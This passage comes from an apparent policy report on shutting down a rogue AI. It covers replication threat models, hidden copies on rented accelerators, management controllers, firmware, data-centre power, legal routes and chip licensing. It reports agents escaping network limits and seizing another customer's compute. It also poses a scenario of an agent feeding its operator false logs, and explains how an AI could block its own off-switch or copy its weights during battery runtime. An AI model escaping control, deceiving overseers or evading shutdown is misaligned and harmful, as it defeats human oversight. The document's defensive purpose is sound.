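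Copies of the weights on outside machines would remove that option. In 2024, METR described this danger in its "rogue replication" threat model, in which a model escapes its developer's control, earns or steals money, uses it to obtain computing power and runs more copies of itself. METR saw no decisive barrier to the number of copies becoming very large if models were capable enough. The argument concerned future systems and was based on interviews and rough estimates. No model at the time could have carried out all of these steps.

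The UK government's AI Security Institute has since measured some of the necessary skills. It breaks replication into tasks such as obtaining weights, acquiring computing power and setting up a copy on a new machine. The best models' success rate on these tasks rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025.

This is a steep rise, but a model that succeeds on 60% of the components may be much less likely to complete the whole process. If replication took four steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. Retrying failed steps would improve those odds, while a single step the model could never manage would reduce them to zero. The tests also took place in controlled settings, without a cloud company's fraud department or a security team looking for the intruder.

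The July incident provides some of the missing realism. Agents got around the limits on their network access, collected working credentials and took over a computing environment that somebody else was renting from the cloud company Modal, then used it as a base for the attack. They did this against real defences and without instructions to attack anyone. They did not take the weights out of the developer's systems and run them on somebody else's accelerators, two steps that are essential for an AI to copy itself elsewhere. It is reasonable to conclude that agents can now find and use other people's machines, but the evidence that an AI could establish lasting copies of a frontier model outside its developer's control is still indirect. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, so those two steps are worth watching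 for.

### Would the hardware give it away?

The standard objection is that large models need conspicuous equipment. A model with a trillion parameters, or weights, stored at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so running one copy requires at least 13 accelerator chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At 700 watts per chip, that copy uses about 9 kilowatts. A thousand copies would need 13,000 chips and about 9 megawatts, before counting cooling. Somebody would notice an unexplained load of that size in one building, and the home computers that make up much of a typical botnet could not help run the model.

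But the copies need not be in one building. An AI could spread them over a thousand rented or stolen clusters, each drawing about as much power as a home car charger. A customer of that size would not stand out in a large data centre. The agents' use of the environment on Modal shows that an AI can take over computing power that another customer is paying for, although this is a much smaller feat than taking over 13 accelerators. Accelerators are expensive, and their owner would probably notice slow jobs or a strange bill.

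There are limits to how thinly an AI could spread itself. The chips running one copy have to exchange data for every token, so dividing a copy among distant machines would make it very slow. It could use a smaller model that fits on one or two chips, but that would normally be less capable. (A single running copy can also serve many agents at once, as OpenAI's engines did in July, so the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of copies.)

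The objection is strongest as a reason to expect slow growth. To double in number, the AI's copies need twice as many accelerators, and someone must either pay for the extra ones or not notice that they are being used. The seven doublings in the example might therefore take months, leaving time for further searches. The objection gives much less assurance that responders would find the last few copies. Ten surviving copies of the trillion-parameter model would need only about 130 of the millions of accelerators in use worldwide. Cloud companies could find some of them by inspecting what their customers run, but many customers pay for privacy and would object.

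## How can a shutdown be delivered through physical hardware?

Once responders have found a copy, they can go to its machine instead of sending it a command. They can deliver a payload, such as a clean-up program on a USB drive, or change the machine's physical state by unplugging a cable, opening a switch or removing a disk. Unplugging a cable works whatever the software does, while a clean-up program needs something on the machine to accept and run it.

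Almost all published work on physically stopping an AI is about changing the machine's state. Hardly any proposals involve carrying a program to the AI's machine and running it there. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) comes closest, suggesting that AI data centres might benefit from "safe modes" that they could start up in after an incident. It does not provide a design or specify who would bring the software and on what medium. Some designs for licensed chips would let a person deliver the licence by hand, but a licence allows a chip to keep running rather than stopping it.

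### Stuxnet and hand-carried code

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known evidence that code carried in on physical hardware can work. It sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control network had no connection to the internet. Stuxnet could spread on USB drives, and investigators generally believe that somebody brought it in on a drive or a laptop, knowingly or not. It then spread between the plant's Windows computers until it reached the ones engineers used to program the centrifuges' controllers, and changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

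So removable media can get working code into a machine that no network command can reach, which is one of the four conditions for a successful stop. Stuxnet is poor evidence about the other three. Its makers evidently knew which controllers the plant used and how the centrifuges were arranged, and wrote the code for that target. The worm also relied on unpatched flaws in Windows, so it needed the software on the machines to behave as the makers expected. A centrifuge does not monitor for intruders, but an AI with administrator rights might block removable drives, or notice an unfamiliar program and end it.

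Stuxnet also had a different job from an AI shutdown. It did slow damage over months because nobody noticed it, and the plant went on enriching uranium during that time. A shutdown that left most of the AI running for months would be a failure. Stuxnet also spread to many thousands of computers outside the plant, where it did little because it was designed to attack only one particular arrangement of machinery. A clean-up program that erased files would need to be at least as selective.

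### Disconnecting the machine

Someone standing next to a server can pull out its network cables without relying on the server's software to carry out a command. They need access to the room, the location of the right rack, and a list of every connection, including any wireless link and any separate maintenance cable.

A relay, an electrically operated switch, can do the same job without a person at the rack. If it is wired like a factory emergency stop, it also disconnects the machine when somebody cuts its control wire. Engineers would say the relay has opened, but the safety mechanism has failed closed because the traffic has stopped.

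An isolated machine can keep computing, but it may not be able to run the model on its own. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example needs at least 13 accelerators, and AI servers commonly hold eight, so one copy would have to span two servers. Unplugging the cables between them would stop the model from producing any output. A smaller model that fits on one server would keep running, so responders would also have to cut the server's power.

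Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *Guillotine*, propose building disconnection into the data centre. Their scheme for confining a dangerous AI has three physical levels:

- **Offline.** Electromechanical switches power down the processors and disconnect all the network and power cables. Staff can reverse this.
- **Decapitation.** The mechanism damages the cables, so somebody has to replace them by hand before the AI can run again.
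- **Immolation.** Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that burns out electronics) destroys the processors, the cables and the cooling equipment.

Seven administrators control these levels from a console with its own wiring to the machines. Any three can tighten the isolation, but five must agree to relax it. These thresholds are meant to withstand an AI that has deceived or manipulated some of the staff. If the AI has won over four administrators, those four cannot release it and the other three can still shut it down. If it wins over a fifth, those five can release it and the remaining two are too few to shut it down.

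The console and the processors also exchange a regular signal, or heartbeat. If either side stops receiving it, the system goes offline. This is a dead man's switch like the one in Control Room, except that it disconnects cables instead of refusing requests.

Under the voting rule Mickens and colleagues describe, three votes are enough to unplug the cables and also enough to burn or flood the building. This looks unwise, because most owners would want more than three people to agree to something so final. But a higher threshold would make it easier for the AI to block the vote, since it would have to win over fewer people.

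All of this is only a proposal, made in a short workshop paper that reports no prototype. Mickens and colleagues want inspectors to visit data centres and check that staff are maintaining the destructive mechanisms. Staff could test the offline switches as often as they liked, but a full test of the destructive mechanisms would destroy the equipment.

### Using the server's management controller

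Most servers contain a second, much smaller computer, called a baseboard management controller (BMC), that can switch off the main one. Data-centre staff use it to manage servers remotely. According to the US National Security Agency (2023), the controller runs independently of the server's operating system and keeps working while the server is shut down. It can turn the power off and on, open a remote console and rewrite firmware, the low-level software inside the hardware (Help Net Security, *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login*, 2026). It can also mount "virtual media", which makes a file on an administrator's computer appear to the server as a disc in its own drive.

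Baseboard management controllers are already used in AI servers. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* lists the company's DGX H100 among the systems that rely on them. They were designed for maintenance but also work as off-switches.

To use one, an administrator logs in to the controller over a network and sends an instruction to turn off the server. A "soft" shutdown sends the operating system a request to close its programs and stop, which an operating system under an AI's control could ignore. A "hard" power-off cuts the main power without relying on the operating system, much like holding down the power button on a laptop. Software that manages many controllers together lets an administrator send the same instruction to a large number of servers.

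The controller works without the operating system, but it is only partly independent. Its instructions usually arrive over a network, and Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* notes that many servers have a single network port, which the controller shares with the main computer. Traffic to the controller then passes through the same cable and switch as the AI's traffic, so a fault or an attack that blocks one can block the other.

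Servers often also have an internal connection that lets the operating system send instructions to the controller without a separate password. Network World warns that this gives anyone with full administrator rights on the server a direct path to the controller. An AI that gained those rights might therefore be able to interfere with its own off-switch. Administrators can turn this connection off where they don't need it.

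The controllers also have a bad security record. At the 2026 DEF CON conference, HD Moore, co-founder of the security company runZero, presented 123 confirmed vulnerabilities in products from eight vendors. He estimated that an intruder could easily get into about a third of the controllers on companies' internal networks, up from roughly 12% before the new flaws came to light. Another security company, Lava, found 36,872 controllers reachable from the public internet, and Moore's own scan found about 51,000. Both companies have some interest in alarming figures, but NVIDIA's researchers also found 18 vulnerabilities in firmware common in the industry and worked with its maker on fixes.

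Although none of these researchers was studying rogue AI, their findings show that a capable intruder of any kind could often take over the controller, and could then make it ignore a power-off instruction or turn the server back on. The server also normally keeps running if the controller crashes.

Operators can do a good deal to protect these controllers. The NSA and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommend isolating the controllers' network connections from other traffic, a precaution that CISA (2023) says operators often overlook. Supermicro tells owners of its servers to accept connections only from known addresses (*BMC Server Management Feature Guide*, 2022). Isolation is harder for customers who rent AI hardware in the cloud, because the provider may run one management network for several customers' machines. Express Computer's *A 20-year-old flaw just exposed thousands of data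 centers* warns that a break-in at one controller could spread to other customers. However, a shared network would also make it easier for a provider to stop an AI running on many servers at once.

A technician on site could avoid the network by connecting a laptop directly to the controller, but unplugging the server would usually be simpler. That would also stop the controller, which otherwise keeps running and can restart the server.

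### Restarting from a trusted disc

Turning off a server leaves the AI's files on its disks. Gruetzemacher stresses that containing an AI is not enough, because the danger returns if the containment is lifted before the threat is removed. Somebody has to establish what is on the machine, and the machine's own operating system may give false information. An AI with administrator rights could have altered the programs that list files and running processes so that they leave out its own.

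The standard practice in computer security is to start a suspect machine from software the intruder has never touched. Responders prepare a small operating system on a clean computer and put it on a disc or a write-protected USB drive, which the suspect machine can read but not change. At the site, they disconnect the networks and cut the power, though they may first copy the machine's memory, which could hold the only record of what the AI was doing. Then they start the machine from the disc or drive.

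The AI's programs are now only data on a disk, which responders examine with tools brought from outside. They can look for weights, saved records of unfinished tasks, stolen passwords and anything set to run at start-up. A file of hundreds of gigabytes is hard to overlook, but if the AI encrypted it, responders may not be able to tell what it contains. Unless they need the disk as evidence, erasing everything may be better than trying to pick out the dangerous parts. They then reinstall the software from a clean source and cancel every password the machine held.

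This hand-carried payload should work against an uncooperative AI because the AI isn't running when the payload starts. The technique is old and widely used against ordinary malware. Nobody appears to have published a version designed and tested for AI servers, a gap that Gruetzemacher's safe modes would fill.

A management controller can deliver the same software remotely, as virtual media, so nobody has to travel. But responders then have to trust the controller and the network used to reach it.

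### Why wiping the disk may not be enough

A server runs firmware before it reads any disc. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), an announcement from the US standards agency, explains that firmware is stored in memory that keeps its contents without power. It therefore remains after someone unplugs the server or wipes its disk. The server's boot firmware also holds the list of places to look for an operating system. An intruder who altered the firmware might prevent the trusted disc from starting, or interfere with what it loads.

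The announcement accompanied SP 800-193, NIST's guidelines on protecting firmware. The public draft of *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) notes that one computer may contain tens or hundreds of small controllers with their own firmware. They are in network cards, graphics processors, power supplies and even some fans. A disk drive also has one, which does the reading and writing. If an intruder altered that firmware, the drive might report that it had erased data when it had not. According to Express Computer, malware in a management controller can survive even the replacement of the disk.

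NIST's guidelines, which were written to address malware and destructive attacks rather than AI, rest on three principles: protection, detection and recovery. Protection mainly means that a device should accept new firmware only if it carries a valid digital signature. The device should also be able to detect corrupted firmware and restore it to a sound state. With all three, it is much easier to clean a server and be confident that it is clean, but the manufacturer has to build them in, and private companies follow the guidelines voluntarily.

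According to Route Fifty's *BIOS' 'privileged position' makes it a target for sophisticated attacks* (2012), an earlier NIST draft on server boot firmware included an option for an administrator who was physically at the machine to install firmware without the usual authentication. A responder could use such an option to replace suspect firmware without relying on the normal update process, but so could anyone else who got into the room, including a technician acting on forged instructions.

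Firmware is very unlikely to contain the AI itself. A boot firmware chip typically holds a few tens of megabytes, while the weights of the trillion-parameter model take up 1,000 gigabytes, more than 10,000 times as much. But the chip might have room for a small program that lets an intruder back in or downloads something larger. Wiping the disks would therefore usually remove the model from that machine, provided the drives actually erase their contents, but it might not keep the model from coming back. Keeping the cleaned server off the network until someone has checked its firmware removes much of that risk.

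The surest remedy is to replace the hardware. Gruetzemacher writes that replacing network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence, but doubts that anyone would do it across society except after a near-existential disaster. Replacing a single server is practical, because the owner can scrap the machine or store it.

### One known server and 200 unknown sites

The methods differ in what they require of the network and the machine:

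| Method | Does a network have to carry the stop? | What has to obey? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a carried program on the live system | No | The operating system | Anything the program misses |
| Unplugging network cables | No | Nothing on the machine | A model that fits on the isolated machine |
| Hard power-off through the management controller | Usually | The controller | Files on disk, and a controller that can restart the server |
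| Restarting from a trusted disc and wiping | No | The firmware | Altered firmware |

Every row applies only if someone has already found the machine and recognised the AI on it. If a company knows that one copy is on one server in its own building, this condition is met and a physical stop works very well. A technician can unplug the server within minutes of reaching it. Inspecting and wiping it may take a day or more, but the AI is not running in the meantime.

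Suppose there are 200 copies, each on a server at a different unknown site. A search has a 95% chance of finding each one, and a network command works on 90% of the servers that the search finds. On average, the search finds 190 copies and the command stops 171 of them, which leaves 29 running. If responders instead visit the sites and unplug the servers, and this always works, they also stop the 19 copies that the command failed to stop, which leaves only the 10 that the search missed.

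Recognition causes trouble too. Say investigators have to pick out the 200 sites from 10,000 that run similar equipment, and they wrongly suspect 1% of the innocent ones. That adds 98 sites, so about a third of the 288 visits would unplug somebody else's lawful business. With 20 teams making two visits a day each, the work would take just over a week. Any copies that learned of the first visits would have days to move. To surprise them all, responders would need 288 teams at the same moment, probably in several countries. (The numbers are made up, but more realistic ones would not help with the servers that nobody has found.)

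It would help to know where suitable machines are before an emergency. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how governments could locate the computers used for AI. They favour tracking chips from the factory onwards over trying to detect secret data centres. They argue that inspectors could start now by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Their proposals are meant for treaties between governments, but the resulting register would also help against runaway software by giving responders a list of addresses. It would not show what each chip was running, and it would omit any chips that smugglers had kept off it.

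## Can cutting the electricity stop an AI in a data centre?

Cutting the electricity between a data centre's backup batteries and its chips stops the chips within a fraction of a second. Cutting the grid supply upstream of the batteries normally leaves the computers running. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully force such a shutdown quickly.

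### From the grid to the chip

Electricity usually reaches a large data centre at high voltage. Transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear (large switches and circuit breakers) divides the supply among the parts of the building. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which contains batteries, and through distribution panels to the server racks. Each server converts the power to the low voltage its chips need.

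Generators join this chain ahead of the UPS. When the grid fails, the batteries take over immediately and the generators start a few seconds later, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026). A transfer switch then connects the generators in place of the grid, and the computers never lose power. Most backup generators burn diesel, so they can run as long as somebody delivers fuel. Other sources can last for days too. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) mentions a 2023 test in which Microsoft ran a data centre on hydrogen fuel cells for 48 hours.

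The effect of a power cut therefore depends on where somebody makes it:

| Where the cut comes | What happens to the chips |
|---|---|
| The utility's line or substation | They keep running, on batteries and then on generators |
| The main switchgear, with the generators also locked out | They run until the batteries are empty, usually within minutes |
| The panels between the batteries and the racks | They stop within a fraction of a second |
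| Every power cord of one server | That server stops and its neighbours keep running |

A few minutes of battery power can be long enough for an AI to copy itself elsewhere. A link carrying 100 gigabits a second could send the 1,000-gigabyte weights from the earlier example in 80 seconds. Responders who expect the batteries to take over should therefore disconnect the network before cutting the power. They should also look for a second power cord, because servers usually have at least two, on separate circuits. Some newer racks also have their own batteries, in which case the power has to be cut between those batteries and the servers.

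### The emergency power-off button

Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off control, typically a red button under a cover near the exit. It protects people from fire and electric shock, for example by letting firefighters enter without touching live equipment. Pressing it opens the breakers that feed the room, including those on the output of the UPS, so the batteries can't take over. It normally also stops the room's cooling. The generators may still start, but their power does not reach the racks.

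The emergency power-off button is probably the closest thing a data centre has to the red button people imagine. Its wiring is normally separate from the servers, so an AI with administrator rights on every server still could not block the shutdown. Somebody usually has to reset the breakers by hand before the machines can restart.

However, many of these buttons do not fail closed, meaning that a fault in their wiring does not cut the power. In a common design, pressing the button sends current to a coil, which trips the breaker. If the wire to the coil is broken, pressing the button does nothing. Engineers can instead wire a computer room like a factory emergency stop, so that a broken wire cuts the power, but then one loose connection could black out every customer in the room.

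Owners worry about accidental shutdowns even with the usual design, because people sometimes press the button by mistake. Some data centres have no such button. The US electrical code requires one only in computer rooms that use a particular set of relaxed wiring rules. Without a button, staff would have to open the right breakers one at a time, which is slower but still possible in an emergency.

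### Data centres that kept running without the grid

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Their summary does not name the events, but two in Virginia fit the description. The Wall Street Journal reported both in an article that alchristie reproduces in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*. In July 2024 a high-voltage line failed and about 70 data centres disconnected from the grid. In February 2025 another line malfunctioned and about 40 data centres disconnected. Those 40 had been using as much electricity as more than a million homes.

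These data centres disconnected automatically. Their equipment monitors the grid for disturbances and switches to backup power to protect the computers. The grid operator, PJM, lost less than 2,000 megawatts of demand each time and had to reduce generation quickly to match. To PJM, this would have looked much like dozens of data centres shutting down. If a government had cut those lines to stop an AI, the generators would have started and the AI would have kept running.

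During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to switch to their backup generators so that residents could have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Officials can evidently ask data centres to disconnect at short notice when the aim is to help the grid. The owners could tolerate this request because their computers could keep running.

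Backup power sometimes fails. Malik interviewed more than three dozen power experts for *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, and reports that the power demand of AI chips swings so sharply that batteries, generators and cooling equipment are wearing out early. One expert said that gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis had developed cracks. A grid cut might therefore occasionally stop an AI by luck, but it is not a reliable way to do so.

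Some data centres are also becoming less dependent on the grid. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines to get new data centres running. Developers have proposed 181 gigawatts of fossil-fuel power stations on data-centre sites across the United States, Britain and continental Europe, with 90% of the plants in the US. These figures come from the research company BloombergNEF, via The Guardian and Refresher's Czech report *Hrozba pro klima*. Many of the plants may never be built, and developers describe them as a stopgap until a grid connection is ready.

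A site can also be islanded, meaning that it runs without any grid connection. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) models a site where eight large gas turbines can just meet the peak load, and two more help keep the supply steady when the AI's demand changes. An electricity company would have nothing to disconnect there. The gas company might be able to shut off the gas, but officials would need legal authority over a different utility.

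### When officials would want a power switch

Colgan and colleagues treat a grid cut as the last of six steps, because it is the costliest and least precise:

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The AI conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from the network or revoke its credentials, voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that no human knows about |
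| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network companies, internet exchanges and the building's operator | Officials must reach many private companies, one missed route is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
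| 6. Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers outside the US |

They base their argument on a middle-range scenario, in which a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that somebody can identify, but no developer can shut down the software. They don't base it on a threat to civilisation, since officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency of that size.

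In their example, a mid-sized company licenses a frontier model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent. The hardware is in a colocation data centre, which houses equipment for many companies. The licence restricts what the company may build and sell but gives the model's developer no control over the altered agent or its servers, so step 3 fails.

Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the company's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list of them, so step 2 fails as well. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the people defending against it. Meanwhile it feeds the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

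Most of this is believable after the July incident, and a developer that licenses its weights for private use could easily end up without an off-switch. The false logs are the biggest extrapolation, because the forgeries METR found were crude.

The early steps can fail because the developer is unwilling to act, because the developer is unable to act, because the AI has compromised the systems meant to control it, or because people cannot agree in time that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues point out that these four problems are not independent. A capable AI could cause several at once by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. If the problems were independent and each had a 10% chance of occurring, all four would coincide in only one emergency out of 10,000.

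They identify five failure modes for a shutdown order, including the difficulty of physically locating the AI, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Locating the AI can be difficult even though the scenario assumes identifiable hardware, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible. Responders who know which company rents the hardware must still find out which racks in a shared building to switch off.

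Colgan and colleagues also concede that a power cut is unlikely to work if the AI can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They write that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. That is more plausible for a harness than for a frontier model, which needs accelerators wherever it runs.

### Why a forced shutdown would go through the courts

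American electricity law has no procedure for this kind of emergency. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules anticipate neither an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site nor a computing facility whose activity could harm people thousands of miles away. Utilities generally have a duty to serve their customers, so a utility would want clear legal authority before cutting off a customer because of what its computers were doing.

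Colgan and colleagues expect officials to need a court order if the companies involved will not act voluntarily, and they call a grid cut "at best a weak backstop". A court order also has the practical advantage that a judge can direct it at the data centre's operator. The operator controls the generators, the batteries and the breakers beyond them, while the utility controls only the outside supply.

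The disadvantage is that the process could take so long that the AI copies itself to another site first, as Heatmap notes. American judges can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases, sometimes without hearing the other side. But officials would need convincing evidence, and in the scenario the company could honestly produce logs showing that its agent had done nothing wrong. Officials would have to rely on the victims' records instead, and somebody would have to trace the break-ins in those records to one customer in one building.

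The white paper's conclusion depends on the companies refusing or hesitating. Hosting companies already suspend customers for fraud and abuse, and their contracts usually allow it. If several hospitals traced attacks to the same building, its operator might well switch off the racks that afternoon without waiting for a judge. Colgan and colleagues are right that officials can't count on operators doing this, but it seems the most likely way for their scenario to end.

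### Operators who cooperate and operators who don't

Michael Vermeer of RAND said that stopping an AI "could be trivially easy" if the data centre cooperates. The staff know the building, have the keys and can look up which racks the customer rents. They disconnect the network, open the breakers that feed those racks and check that the servers are off. This stops the AI if it is confined to that building.

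Large AI systems may not be confined to one place. Axios points out that very powerful ones run across multiple computers and systems, so there is "no single plug to pull".

Vermeer also doubts that a company would want to use its switch. He told USA Today that shutting off a data centre stops everything else running there, which exposes the company to liability and angry customers. If the company faces no liability for leaving the AI running, he said, using the switch might not even be rational. Downtime at an AI data centre can cost from several thousand to hundreds of thousands of dollars a minute, according to IBTimes UK's *'Over-Revving the Engine'*. At $100,000 a minute, a day's shutdown would cost $144 million, which could easily exceed what the agent in the scenario had extracted in payments. The company would bear much of that loss, even though stopping the agent would mainly benefit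 strangers.

If the operator cannot be found, police with a warrant could enter the building, but they would need somebody who understood its wiring. If they turned off only the main supply, the generators would start. They would have to either lock out the generators and wait for the batteries to run down, or find the panels between the batteries and the computers and switch off the power there. A site plan filed with the local fire service would save a lot of time.

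### Checking that the machines are off

Anyone who orders a shutdown from a distance needs a way to confirm it happened. Scher and Thiergart's treaty proposals include checks that would also help a court dealing with a reluctant company.

Inspectors could measure how much power a whole data centre draws, but they would also need to know what generation it has on site. A meter on the grid connection reads zero when the building runs on its own diesel generators, so a zero reading alone proves very little. Thermal imaging would help, because working chips give off heat whatever the source of their electricity.

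Unplugging particular servers is harder to confirm from outside, because the few kilowatts saved would be hidden by the normal variation in a large site's power use. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking with cameras or a visit. They also note that AI chips need special racks, cooling and network equipment, so an owner can prove that chips are idle by taking them out and stacking them on a table.

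*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors examine cameras on site that reveal tampering, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency uses. It also recommends checking buildings for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared computers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates regular inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres as free of technological hurdles. But inspectors and cameras can confirm a shutdown within minutes only if they are in place before the emergency.

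### Hospitals, payments and the grid itself

A data centre may run a hospital's patient records or a bank's payment system in the same building as the AI. A sudden power cut stops these too, and can damage data being written at the time. Careful organisations keep a second copy running elsewhere, but others would be offline until the power came back. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend keeping AI chips apart from other important computing. Cutting power to a building that held only AI would still inconvenience the AI's customers, but it would not shut down services such as hospital records.

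Most existing buildings don't offer that choice. Responders could give the other customers notice, but that would also give the AI more time to act. If responders know which racks the AI is on, they can isolate those at once and leave the rest running. Otherwise, they have to weigh the harm of a blackout against the harm of waiting. In the Brown scenario, hospitals could suffer either way, since the agent has broken into hospital systems and might do worse. A short outage would be easier to justify there than against an agent that was only committing fraud.

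Cutting off several large sites at once could also disturb the grid. Power stations cannot reduce their output immediately, so a sudden fall in demand leaves a surplus that speeds up their generators and raises the frequency of the supply. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) relates the size of the initial disturbance to the power lost and to the energy stored in the spinning generators. The standard formula for how fast the frequency starts to rise is

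rate = (power lost ÷ system capacity) × normal frequency ÷ (2 × H)

where H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the stored energy could supply the system's full capacity. Take a system of 100,000 megawatts running at 60 hertz, with H equal to 4 seconds. Losing 1,500 megawatts of demand makes the frequency rise at about 0.11 hertz per second at first, and losing 5,000 megawatts makes it rise at about 0.38. (These are round numbers, not a model of PJM.) Mike Bryson, PJM's senior vice president of operations, said the Virginia events caused concern but no emergency, and that what worried him was losing 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts. A government that planned to shut down many data centres together would need to warn the grid operator or spread the cuts over several minutes.

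### Making a switch a condition of connection

One proposed remedy is to require a large AI data centre to have a physical shutdown control before it may connect to the grid. The utility would only need a certificate from a competent inspector that the control existed and worked, much as utilities often wait for an electrical inspection before they energise a new building. It would not have to judge whether the AI was dangerous. The requirement would address Colgan and colleagues' complaint that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out that decision.

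Authorities already attach conditions to large electricity connections for reasons other than stopping an AI. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian utility, can make its blockchain customers cut their demand by up to 95% at two hours' notice. Particle News' *States and grid operators advance emergency cutoffs for AI data centers* reports that a new Texas law requires regulators to set standards for disconnecting large users in grid emergencies. The Compute Law Blog puts the threshold at 75 megawatts. PJM, a US grid operator, has proposed that some new data centres not be guaranteed service in an emergency, over the objections of technology groups and several governors.

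These rules protect the grid, and a data centre that switches to its own generators relieves the grid just as much as one that stops computing. A rule meant to stop an AI would have to require cutting the backup supply as well. It would also have to require tests under load, since a switch that nobody has tried may not work. Owners would resist tests that interrupted service to paying customers, but dividing the building into zones would make both the tests and a real shutdown less disruptive.

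Federal regulators have had an opportunity to add such conditions. In April 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission announced that it would act by the end of June on the rules for connecting large electricity users to the grid. IFP's *Speed for security bargain for AI data centers* (2026) urged the commission to combine that reform with security standards. Those standards would help keep intruders out of the data centre and the grid, but that would not give officials a way to switch the data centre off.

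A grid connection rule does not apply to an off-grid site, and a strict one might encourage more developers to build their own power stations. Building and fire codes might be a better place for the requirement for an off-switch, because they apply whatever a building's source of electricity and fire services already have a reason to want a switch that works. But new codes often exempt existing buildings, so legislators would have to cover those separately.

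## How would an off-switch built into AI chips work?

A chip in an unknown building, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet, cannot receive an order to switch off. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a dead man's switch inside the chip. The chip would need a licence to keep computing, and each licence would be a signed message that allows a limited amount of work. To stop the chip, the issuer would stop providing licences, and the chip would halt when its last one ran out.

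Forzani's circuit disables a chip when a signed message arrives, so an AI could defeat it by blocking the message. Cutting the chip off from the outside world wouldn't defeat Petrie's scheme, because the chip needs a supply of licences to keep working.

No chip with such a switch appears to be in use. The scheme also has a serious weakness, because an AI hiding on someone else's licensed chips would already have the permission it needed.

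### From operating licences to firmware

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a research organisation in Washington, recommended "operating licenses" for the AI chips in data centres. According to *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024), a government or an international regulator could issue the licences and renew them periodically, and could cut off an owner's access to AI training by refusing to renew.

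O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, divide a chip-licensing scheme into three parts. A licence sets how much work the chip may do, a meter counts the work, and a "throttling action" slows or stops the chip when it has no valid licence left. They point to an existing commercial version, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of their chips. A lock on AI chips would have to withstand much more determined attacks than Intel's, because a smuggler who broke it could gain a working data centre rather than a few extra features.

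*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how to add licences to chips that people already own by updating their firmware. Each licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, the licence's own serial number and a number of clock cycles, the ticks that keep the chip's circuits in step. The firmware checks that the regulator signed the licence, that it belongs to this chip, and that its serial number is higher than any the chip has used before. The chip then counts down the cycles and halts at zero unless another licence is waiting. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, or about 7.7 days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

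The main attraction of firmware is that it could be deployed quickly. Petrie thought developers could produce a robust version in six months and that existing chips could have it within a year. NVIDIA's public documents suggested that its H100 chip already had the necessary security features. More than two years later, no manufacturer appears to have released such an update.

The lock also depends entirely on the firmware. If the manufacturer releases a flawed version, owners of chips last updated before that release could exploit the flaw indefinitely. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of secure memory for recording used licences, so each licence might have to last a long time. Owners could also save up licences to use after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

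### Inside a security block

Petrie's later design replaces the single lock with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block works independently:

1. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key and sends the licence back.
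3. The block checks the signature with the matching public key, which is part of its wiring. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation that passes through the block reduces the allowance by one.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the piece of essential logic that it controls.

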